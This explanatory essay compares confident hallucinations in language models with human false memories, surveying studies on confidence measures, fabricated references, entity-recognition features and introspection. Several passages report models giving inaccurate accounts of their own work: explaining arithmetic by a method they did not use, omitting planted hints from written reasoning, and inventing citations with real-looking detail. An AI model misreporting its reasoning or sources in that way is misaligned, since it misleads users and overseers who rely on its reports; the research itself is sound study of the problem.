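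The models always identified their own words when the question came straight after the pair. When it came after a block of 10 or 20 pairs and they received no feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, crediting the user with the rest. This error resembles what may happen when someone thinks of "sleep" during a list and later reports hearing it. However, most of the models could hardly tell the two sources apart and tended to credit the user. Only Llama 3.3 70B clearly distinguished them. Ranjan and colleagues also left the limit on input length at the software's default, so any conversation that exceeded it would have lost its earliest words.

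After the delay, the models' confidence did not indicate whether they had named the right source. Within a conversation, average confidence ratings for right and wrong answers differed by only 0.001 of a point. The models rated right answers 0.06 of a point higher than wrong ones without feedback and 0.06 lower with it. Ratings differed far more between models than between right and wrong answers.

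## When a model is as sure of a hallucination as of a correct answer

Researchers have rarely measured how confident language models are in critical lures, but they have often measured models' confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions. These questions are in one way closer to the human memory test, because the model has no list to check and must answer from what it learned in training. Some of its answers are *hallucinations*, false statements that it presents as fact. If hallucinations usually came with low confidence, a developer could have the model say "I don't know" whenever its confidence fell below a threshold.

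### Three measures of confidence

Researchers use three numbers as a model's confidence. The first, word probability, is the probability the model gave to the words it wrote, since it gives one to every possible next word (or part of a word). The second, a stated rating, is the model's answer when asked how sure it is. The third, agreement, is how often the model's answers match when researchers ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A common version of agreement, *semantic entropy*, groups the answers by meaning and is zero when they all mean the same thing.

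Word probability and agreement between repeated answers can differ on how sure a model is of a single answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, when asked who wrote the song "The Climb", answered "Miley Cyrus", who sang it but didn't write it. The model gave the start of that answer a probability of only 0.42. But when it answered ten more times, the semantic entropy was practically zero, meaning that the answers agreed almost completely.

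The remaining probability likely went to other ways of starting the same answer, such as "singer Miley Cyrus". If it had gone to other people's names, ten matching answers would have been very unlikely (0.42¹⁰, or about 1 in 6,000). Simhi and colleagues did not ask the model to rate its confidence, and that rating could have differed from both numbers. A model writes its rating as new text, so it could write "95%" or "60%" after the same answer.

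Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, compared the measures on the same answers to trivia questions. They also used a hybrid called P(True), in which the model sees its own answer and judges whether it is true, and researchers look up the probability of the word "True". For each measure, they calculated the model's average confidence in its right answers and counted the wrong answers that scored above it. They call these errors *delusions*:

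| Model | Wrong answers | Confident by word probability | Confident by agreement | Confident by P(True) | Confident by stated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 32% | 17% | 43% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 21% | 32% | 49% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 26% | 20% | 35% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25% | 23% | 42% | 72% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 32% | 53% | 78% | 39% |

The last four columns give shares of the wrong answers. For Qwen2.5 7B, about a fifth of the errors were confident by word probability and more than three quarters by stated rating. The two large models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors were confident by agreement and P(True).

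If a measure's scores were unrelated to whether answers were right, and were spread evenly around their average, about half of the wrong answers would score above the average for right answers and count as confident. Word probability, at 21% to 32%, therefore does help separate right answers from wrong ones. A share can exceed 50% even when a measure is no worse than chance. If a model writes "95%" after most of its right answers and a lower number after a few, the average falls below 95%, and every wrong answer rated 95% counts as confident. When Xu and colleagues replaced the scores with ranks to make the measures more comparable, the share for P(True) in Qwen2.5 72B fell from 72% to 36%, but the share for stated ratings in Qwen2.5 7B stayed at 78%.

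### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

A model can be confident in a wrong answer because it learned something false. To exclude that explanation, Simhi and colleagues took questions from two standard collections and kept only those that a model consistently answered correctly over several attempts. They then put a short introduction before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a hard test.

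The models now got about 2% to 20% of the questions wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the introduction. To see how many of these errors were confident, Simhi and colleagues found the confidence threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above it. This happened whether they measured confidence by word probability, by the gap in probability between the two most likely first words, or by semantic entropy.

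In one set of results, about 20% of Mistral's wrong answers had a word probability of 0.5 or more. For the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more. Simhi and colleagues take this as a sign of poorer calibration. But it doesn't necessarily make the errors harder to catch, because the probabilities of right answers may have risen too, and a developer could raise the threshold to match.

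The two introductions produced confident errors on the same questions more often than chance would, so the errors were not random slips. For the instruction-trained Mistral, 36% of the trivia questions that caused a confident error with at least one introduction did so with both, compared with an overlap of 8% for random selections of the same number of errors.

Some of the errors, however, may be correct answers marked wrong. The paper prints six examples. In one, the model calls the measure of the number of species in an area "species richness", the usual term in ecology, but the answer key has "biodiversity". In another, it names Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker played her in the 2018 remake, while the key has June Lockhart, from the original series. Mistakes like these in an answer key tend to show up as confident errors because the model's answer is well supported,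 so the true share is probably lower than reported.

The clearer errors in the paper look a lot like critical lures. The instruction-trained Mistral named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, with a probability of 0.99. Rowling is the name most strongly associated with the book, as Miley Cyrus is with "The Climb".

### Errors that a model repeats every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that can't be found by comparing a model's answers to the same question. They asked a model each question once in the normal way and then 15 more times with some randomness. If the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all had the same meaning as the first, they called it a *self-consistent error*.

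Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one attempt to the next. The number of self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well different measures separate right answers from wrong ones in four models. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the models and two sets of questions. Each figure is an AUROC, the chance that a measure rates a randomly chosen right answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50.

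| Measure | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Word probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy did poorly because of how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. For each error, all 15 repeated answers agree, so the entropy is as low as it can be, while some right answers vary a little and look less certain. The results for the other measures are more informative. Word probability was often close to useless for these errors, although their definition didn't require that.

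A *probe* is a small program trained to use the numbers inside a model, as it processes an answer, to predict whether the answer is right. The probes did much better than the other measures, so the models contained information about these errors that word probability and agreement did not capture. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its results for self-consistent errors fell to 0.69–0.79, so part of what a probe learns seems specific to one kind of question.

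Adding a second model helped because different models tended to make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. With word lists, by contrast, different groups of people tend to accept the same lures. The 9.6% figure is low partly because Llama has five times as many parameters as Qwen and should make fewer errors anyway.

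### Where confident errors come from

Xu and colleagues trained models on questions about invented creatures and things, so that prior knowledge could not interfere. The models still made some confident errors when the training data contained no false answers. For each of these errors, the training data held on average 27 other similarly worded questions whose answer was the one the model wrongly gave. In much the same way, fifteen words about sleep can lead a listener to remember a related word that was not on the list.

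Removing the most similar training questions reduced wrong answers from 6.8% to 3.8%, and confident errors from 0.7% of all answers to 0.1%. Xu and colleagues also added false answers to the training data. Confident errors rose quickly when the false answers were concentrated on a few alternatives. When the same number were scattered, the model was less likely to become confident in any one of them.

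*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem, in which one condition in a question can outweigh the others. The question "Who wrote 'The Climb'?" specifies a song and a role. If most text about the song mentions its singer, a model may give the title more weight than the word "wrote". Zhang and colleagues call this *knowledge overshadowing* and found that it can happen even when every statement in the training data is true.

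According to *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), these errors become more common as models get larger and as the dominant fact grows more popular relative to the other. The proposed reason is that the model overgeneralises from popular facts. The ability to generalise improves under the same conditions, so a developer can't simply train the overgeneralisation away. However, the overshadowed fact often still exists in the model. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) traces the competing pathways inside models and uses them to detect overshadowing.

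The most controlled experiment on misleading associations comes from Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They linked surnames to some of these facts, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. A person's surname determined the linked fact with probability ρ, and otherwise the fact was random. Raising ρ therefore strengthened the association without changing anything else.

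Several methods detected hallucinations well when ρ was zero, but most of them, including word probability and probes, did badly when it was 0.9. Wang and colleagues then trained models to say "I don't know" about people who were not in the training data. The stronger the association, the less often the models gave that answer, and the worse they remembered facts about people who were in the data. Both the 100-million-parameter and billion-parameter models were affected.

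Only "I don't know" counted as correct for an unknown person. But with ρ at 0.9, guessing a linked fact from the surname would be right at least nine times out of ten. Some of the answers counted as failures were therefore sensible guesses, although a user would still want to know that they were guesses.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, using short factual questions. They measured how often the people and things in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's usual answer. The more often they appeared together, the higher the models rated their confidence and the more consistently they gave the same answer. This is weaker evidence, because names also appear together when the answer is true. In two smaller models, however, methods for detecting wrong answers got steadily worse as this overlap increased, and where it was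 highest, most were barely better than guessing.

### Why training rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. A model first learns to predict text. If it can't tell a false statement from a true one, as with a stranger's birthday, it will sometimes produce the false one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that a model which predicts text well should hallucinate at some minimum rate, even under ideal conditions. Later training can lower that rate but makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

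Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations then persist because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so training for high scores teaches it to guess. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *k* points. With a chance *p* of being right, the average score for answering is:

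*p* − (1 − *p*) × *k*

The expected score for answering is better than zero only if *p*, the probability of being right, is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*), where *k* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, guessing is always better than not answering. With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of nine points, only if it is more than 90% likely.

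This explains why a model would present an uncertain guess as fact. A penalty should work well against that, because the model can decline to answer when its confidence is low. It would do much less about the Harry Potter answer, because a model that gives "J.K. Rowling" a probability of 0.99 would answer under any of these rules.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests rather than add separate tests for hallucination. At least one widely followed ranking has partly done this. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models from many developers, published a new version of its overall index. One factual test counts for 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating.

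### How often current models hallucinate

That test is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which asks difficult factual questions and lets models decline to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model got wrong, only partly answered, or declined.

In late 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon was next at 11%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, at 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of 46. The other figures in this table follow from those results, leaving aside partial answers in the last column:

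| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, as share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 76% |

Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on a test without penalties, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher when each wrong answer loses a point. The two models illustrate the choice that Kalai and colleagues describe.

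A model's hallucination rate can rise without the model making any new errors. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, the rate rises to 67% (20/30). Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher rate than Claude Fable 5 on the previous version of the test (72.6% against 63.6%), while its accuracy rose only from 65.4% to 67.2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes the higher rate to the model attempting more questions.

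Models have improved a lot in a year. In November 2025, even the best scored only slightly above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The 2026 version of the test has harder questions, and the leading score is 54. On the previous version, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43.

Developers also publish their own figures, from different tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic report, gives results for Claude Mythos Preview on 100 hard questions without web search. The model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. OpenAI's hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra is much lower, but Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed it from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours of the launch announcement. In the same edit, OpenAI lowered the figure for the previous model,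 GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance.

These figures measure how often a model answers when it should have declined, not how its confidence in those wrong answers compares with its confidence in right ones. The studies that compare the two mostly used 2024 and 2025 models, many of which were small.

### What a confidence threshold can remove

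The word-list experiments suggest an argument about models:

1. Some false answers produce the same internal signal as true answers.
2. A model's confidence is a reading of that signal.
3. So no confidence threshold can remove those false answers without removing true ones at the same rate.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Of the 20 wrong answers, 15 have low confidence, and the other 5 have the same distribution of confidence as the right answers. A threshold that rejects the 15 and keeps 90% of the right answers will also keep 90% of the 5, leaving 72 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones, so 94% are right. A stricter threshold that keeps only half of the right answers leaves 40 right and 2.5 wrong, which is still 94% right.

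The threshold raises accuracy from 80% to 94%, so it is well worth having. Making it stricter beyond that point reduces the number of answers without improving accuracy. The shared-strength model of the DRM illusion predicts the same for lures and the words people heard.

The argument is valid, so whether it is sound depends on its two premises. How closely the signal for false answers matches the signal for true ones depends on the measure. Self-consistent errors match correct answers on agreement by definition. Their word probabilities also come close to those of correct answers in some of the models that Tan and colleagues tested. P(True) usually distinguished the same errors from correct answers better than chance, so the premise is too strong for that measure. It is also too strong for people, who in most experiments with an immediate test are somewhat less sure of lures than of studied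 words.

Combining measures also helps. When Xu and colleagues combined word probability, agreement and P(True) by rank, 13% to 23% of the wrong trivia answers still scored above the average right answer. For each of the five models, this share was lower than with any of the three measures alone.

The frequency of confident errors depends heavily on the questions, just as the frequency of people's false memories depends on the lures, so a low rate in one experiment does not show that such errors are too rare to matter. In Simhi and colleagues' experiment with Mistral and the child's school project, the model got about 3.5% of the trivia questions wrong, and about a fifth of those errors were confident, or 0.7% of all answers. But the experiment included only questions that the model could answer. Xu and colleagues used ordinary trivia questions, and errors with above-average word probability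 made up 6% to 15% of all answers. If Tan and colleagues are right that self-consistent errors do not decline as models grow, confident errors will become rarer among all answers only as fast as other improvements remove them, and they will make up a growing share of the mistakes that get past a threshold.

A stronger objection is to the second premise. A model's stated confidence doesn't have to follow its word probabilities, because developers can train it separately. They could ask the model many questions with known answers and reward it for confidence ratings that match how often it is right. It might learn, for instance, to give lower ratings to its answers about who wrote a song than to its answers about who sang it.

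Such training can improve calibration, but calibration alone does not answer the argument. Wang and colleagues show this with a proof about a simplified learning system in which each item has a label of +1 or −1. In one region, an association predicts the label correctly 99% of the time, so the average label there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, or −0.98 where the association predicts −1. In another region, the labels are random. The system memorises all its training items and, given enough of them, outputs about ±0.98 for new items in the first region and close to 0 for new items in the second.

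If we treat the size of the output as the system's confidence, any fixed threshold below 0.98 will accept its guesses about new items in the first region. Wang and colleagues conclude that detection by confidence fails there. But those guesses are right 99% of the time, so high confidence in them is justified. Even a perfectly calibrated system would make the remaining 1% of errors with high confidence, because nothing it has learned distinguishes them from the correct guesses. It seems that a threshold between 0.98 and 1 could still accept memorised items and reject guesses, although a real model's confidence is probably too noisy for such a narrow gap to be useful.

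Training can teach a model to separate right answers from wrong ones only if they differ in some way inside the model, and the probes suggest that they often do. The evidence on training is less encouraging. Xu and colleagues trained models to say "I don't know" to questions they had answered wrongly, and the models learned to decline ordinary errors more readily than confident ones. The models also tended to stand by confident errors when asked to reconsider. Wang and colleagues found refusal training less effective where associations were strong. Both studies trained models to refuse, though, and training them to give graded ratings might work better.

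Information from outside the model avoids the problem, because the argument applies only to the model's own signal. Xu and colleagues had three other models check each answer from Llama 3.1 8B. Requiring all three to approve cut confident errors from 7.3% of all answers to 1.2%. It also removed more than half of the right answers, which fell from 69% to 31%. About 92% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 71% before.

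Looking up the facts worked better. When Xu and colleagues gave the same model 20 relevant passages with each question, confident errors fell by 65%, to 2.6% of answers, and correct answers rose to 88%. Other errors fell by 68%, so the passages corrected the model almost as often when it had been confident as when it had not.

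## Supporting detail and claims of recall in model answers

Chatbot users rarely see a model's word probabilities, but they do see the text of its answer. That text may include names, dates, page numbers or a phrase like "as I recall", which users may take as signs that the answer is right. In word-list studies, people report less detail on average for lures than for studied words, but they report detail for enough lures that it can't be used to tell false memories from true ones. Detail should be an even weaker sign in a model's answer, because the model predicts a plausible author or page number in the same way as the rest of the text.

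### Invented references

References make a good test because researchers can look up whether a paper exists and then check each detail. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from biomedical papers and removed one reference from each. They asked 26 models to supply the missing reference without searching the web. Each answer had to include a title, authors, journal, year and identifier (a code that leads to one particular paper). They classified 24,518 responses:

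| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Real paper, with an identifier that led to it | 31% |
| Real paper, but no identifier that led to it | 12% |
| No such paper found | 55% |
| Model declined | 2% |

The five models first released in 2026 invented 35% of the papers they cited. The instructions asked for every detail, so a complete reference showed little except that the model had followed them.

When the paper was real and the identifier worked, the journal and year were correct at least 95% of the time, but the author list was correct only 52% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the model had made up the others. This resembles the voice experiments, in which people remembered a word they had heard but named the wrong speaker.

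References invented by language models often include real details, much as people attach true details of studied words to a lure. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that the fabricated references often combined real authors' names with fictitious titles. Readers who recognise the names may wrongly trust the reference.

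Some details have been more common in false references than in true ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an early finding that 18% of fabricated references included a hyperlink, compared with 5% of real ones. Newer models may not show the same pattern, but the finding shows that adding detail can make an answer less likely to be true.

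Detail is still useful because it gives people something to check. If an identifier leads to the paper named in the reference, the paper exists, but a reference that fails this check can also name a real paper. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, about 18% of the references that failed did so (12.0 of 67.4 percentage points). One reference gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

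A model's willingness to answer also does not reliably indicate whether its references are real. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52% of the requests on the grounds that it could not supply reliable information, yet it fabricated 21% of the references it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13%. Web search does not guarantee that a model will copy a reference correctly. *GhostCite* (2026) found that 14% to 95% of citations from 13 models were invalid, and that online search had no consistent effect.

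### Asking who wrote it

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested whether questions about a reference could reveal that it was invented, without anyone looking it up. They asked each of six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics and counted a title as real if a search engine found it. By this measure, GPT-4 made up 47% of its 1,000 titles and the other models made up 60% to 77%.

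They then asked each model about its own titles in two ways. The *direct* question was whether the paper existed. They asked it ten times and counted the "yes" answers. The *indirect* question was who wrote the paper. They asked it three times in separate conversations and had the model estimate how much the author lists overlapped.

In one example, a model twice said that a paper existed, but named three authors in one conversation and two different ones in another. Models often named inconsistent authors for invented papers and the same authors for real ones. For GPT-4, the AUROC was .88 for the indirect question, which asked for the authors, and .89 for the best direct question, which asked whether the paper existed, compared with .50 for guessing. The indirect question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two kinds of question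 worked best.

The idea came from police interviews, in which detectives question people separately and ask them to describe what they saw instead of answering yes or no. It also resembles asking people how the lure "sleep" sounded instead of whether they heard it. Their answers about a lure's voice are likewise less stable than those about a studied word's voice. A witness who is asked the same question three times can remember and repeat the first answer, but a model normally can't do this in a new conversation. Consistent answers are therefore stronger evidence from a model than from a witness.

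The method fails when an invented title strongly suggests a particular author. GPT-4 made up the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times. Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. For an invented title on exploratory data analysis, it named John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on the subject, two times out of three. The titles suggest these names in roughly the way that a list of related words suggests "sleep" when "sleep" is not on the list.

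Fifty of the passages that Topaz and colleagues later used had contained a fabricated reference when they were published. The models hardly ever reproduced it, and when they fabricated a reference, they generally made up a different one. If inventions vary that much, comparing a model's answers should catch many of them, but it can't catch self-consistent errors like those that Tan and colleagues studied. The method could also reject real papers, because a model that knows only the first author might fill in different coauthors each time. Topaz and colleagues did not test whether the names changed.

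Agreement about details is a measure of confidence that researchers get by asking about something other than the original claim. It is more informative than the presence of detail, but it has the same weakness as other kinds of agreement when an association is strong.

### What detail does to readers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people and models can tell which of a model's answers are right. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers measured the model's confidence from its probabilities, which participants did not see. For trivia questions, they used P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true.

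| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | .75 | .59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | .75 | .60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | .78 | .59 |

The model's hidden confidence number separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did by reading the explanation, and people did only a little better than guessing. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which may have improved the number's performance. Participants mostly lacked expertise in the multiple-choice subjects, and experts would presumably get more from an explanation. Participants who saw trivia questions were told not to look up the answers.

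In the second experiment, 179 other people saw model answers that varied in stated confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and in the length of the explanation (long, short or none). The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones, depending on the model.

People trusted answers more when the model sounded surer and when the explanation was longer. The evidence for a difference between long and short explanations was strong, as the results were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it didn't (a Bayes factor of 25). Yet people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUROC .54) than with no explanation (.57). The models wrote each explanation for an answer they had already chosen, so a longer one could not have made the answer more accurate.

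Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the model's wording matched its measured confidence, such as "not sure" when the number was low. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording is therefore useful to readers if it is tied to a number that tracks accuracy.

Citations have a similar effect on trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because of what they found or because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it.

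Many people don't check the references AI gives them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify references from AI, but 42% said they copy ready-formatted references without checking them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 100 hallucinated citations that appeared in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Every citation had several details wrong, and 66 were complete fabrications.

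### Recognising a name without recalling the facts

Someone can find a name familiar without being able to recall anything about the person. Researchers have found signs of a similar difference between familiarity and recall inside language models, and it may explain some invented references.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied small Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many *features*, each active for a certain kind of text. They found one feature that was active mainly for basketball players, films, songs and cities the model knew, and another for those it didn't. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated the first and "Michael Joordan" the second.

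When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, it declined nearly every question about unfamiliar names and could even refuse a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer about.

This doesn't yet separate recognising a name from recalling facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They would often have discarded names that the model recognised but knew few facts about.

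The researchers also asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew each name. It tended to answer "yes" even for names it didn't know, although its internal features separated known from unknown names well. Its internal activity was therefore better evidence of whether it knew a name than its answer was.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such features interact in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Their account of the error goes like this:

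1. A user's question activates "can't answer" features by default. These push the model towards an apology, and features for unfamiliar names push it the same way.
2. Karpathy's name weakly activates features for people and answers the model knows.
3. Those features suppress the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, so the model doesn't apologise.
4. The model still has to name a paper. It associates Karpathy with deep learning and gives the title of a famous deep learning paper.

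To test this account, the researchers suppressed the "known" features. The "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough suppression the model declined to answer. They also asked the model about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the paper. The model normally said it couldn't name a paper by Batson, but it made one up when they activated the "known" features.

In this example, recognising the person switched off a refusal that only knowledge of the paper should have switched off. The answer includes a real person and a real title, and only the connection between them is false. This is much like accepting a lure because it seems familiar and then finding a detail to go with it.

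The evidence comes from a few chosen examples in one small model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to change the features by large amounts to affect the answers. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan, so other mechanisms must also be involved.

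Newer models can still mistake one name for another. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to know only about 5% of made-up names, but took slightly altered names of public figures for the real people 66% of the time. Often that may be a sensible response to an apparent typo. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that when given a name they don't know, some models tend to decline, while others always write a confident-looking biography. A biography from one of the latter models is therefore not evidence that it knows the person.

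### Models' accounts of their own answers

A model can also support an answer by explaining how it reached it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but they found that the model had used a different one. One path inside the model estimated that the sum was near 92, another worked out that it ended in 5, and the model combined the two. People may likewise find a reason for remembering "needle" only after deciding that they remember it.

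Models also leave out influences on their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models used hints that researchers had planted in a question, but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. Models' explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave them to other models that were trying to predict the first models' behavior, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

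An explanation can help with prediction without revealing anything private, however, if it describes what most models would do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this by asking models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected. They compared the predictions with the models' measured behaviour in nine evaluations:

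| Question | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| About itself, given a description of the situation | .04 |
| About itself, given the exact test questions | .24 |
| About capable AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | .28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | .35 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI in general. The recent models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, had no clear advantage in predicting their own tendencies. The study tested predictions about behaviour rather than reports on a particular answer, so it doesn't rule out that models sometimes have access to what is happening inside them.

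Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested that more directly by changing a model's internal activity and checking whether the model detected the change. For example, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that text in capital letters produces, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and correctly identified the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything from which they could have inferred it.

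Models have some access to their internal states, but it is unreliable. They added descriptions, such as that the thought felt "overly intense", which Lindsey could not verify and thinks they may have made up. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often tell that something unusual had happened without being able to say what. When they guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete things like "apple". A model can therefore be right that something is there and still make up what it is.

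Another of Lindsey's experiments comes close to planting a false memory. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model replied that it was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer depended on its internal activity but was wrong about where the word had come from.

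*Don't Ask* (2026) found that a model's numerical ratings of its emotion-like states responded to changes inside the model, but that asking for the ratings also disturbed those states. The study did not test confidence, but if the same is true there, a stated "95%" might partly reflect the effect of the question.

### What "I recall" could mean

When people make a remember judgment about "sleep", they are making a claim about a particular event, the moment a voice spoke the word. The claim can be false, but both the person and the experimenter know which event it refers to. A model that writes "I recall a 2019 paper on this" usually has no such event to refer to. Its parameters were adjusted during training on a vast amount of text, and although it may be able to reproduce some of that text, training was not designed to record when the model processed a given paper.

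The phrase could mean more when the source is in the model's input, such as a paper the user has uploaded. The model can then look back at the text, and anyone can check whether it did so correctly. Even so, a model can get the source wrong, and the models Ranjan and colleagues tested often did.

Models also learn from text in which people say "I recall" before things they remember, half remember or guess. A model can learn where the phrase belongs in a sentence without learning to use it only when it has a particular kind of evidence. Lindsey makes a similar point about introspection in general, since training data contain many examples of people describing their thoughts.

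Psychologists checked people's "remember" judgments by comparing how often people made them for studied words, lures and unrelated words. Researchers could check models' claims of recall the same way, by counting how often "I recall" comes before real and invented references, including invented ones that closely resemble real papers.

That would show whether the phrase helps to identify true answers. To test whether it reflects anything like recollection, researchers would also have to change what the model has stored about a paper, keep the paper's name just as familiar, and check whether the phrase disappears from the model's answers about it.
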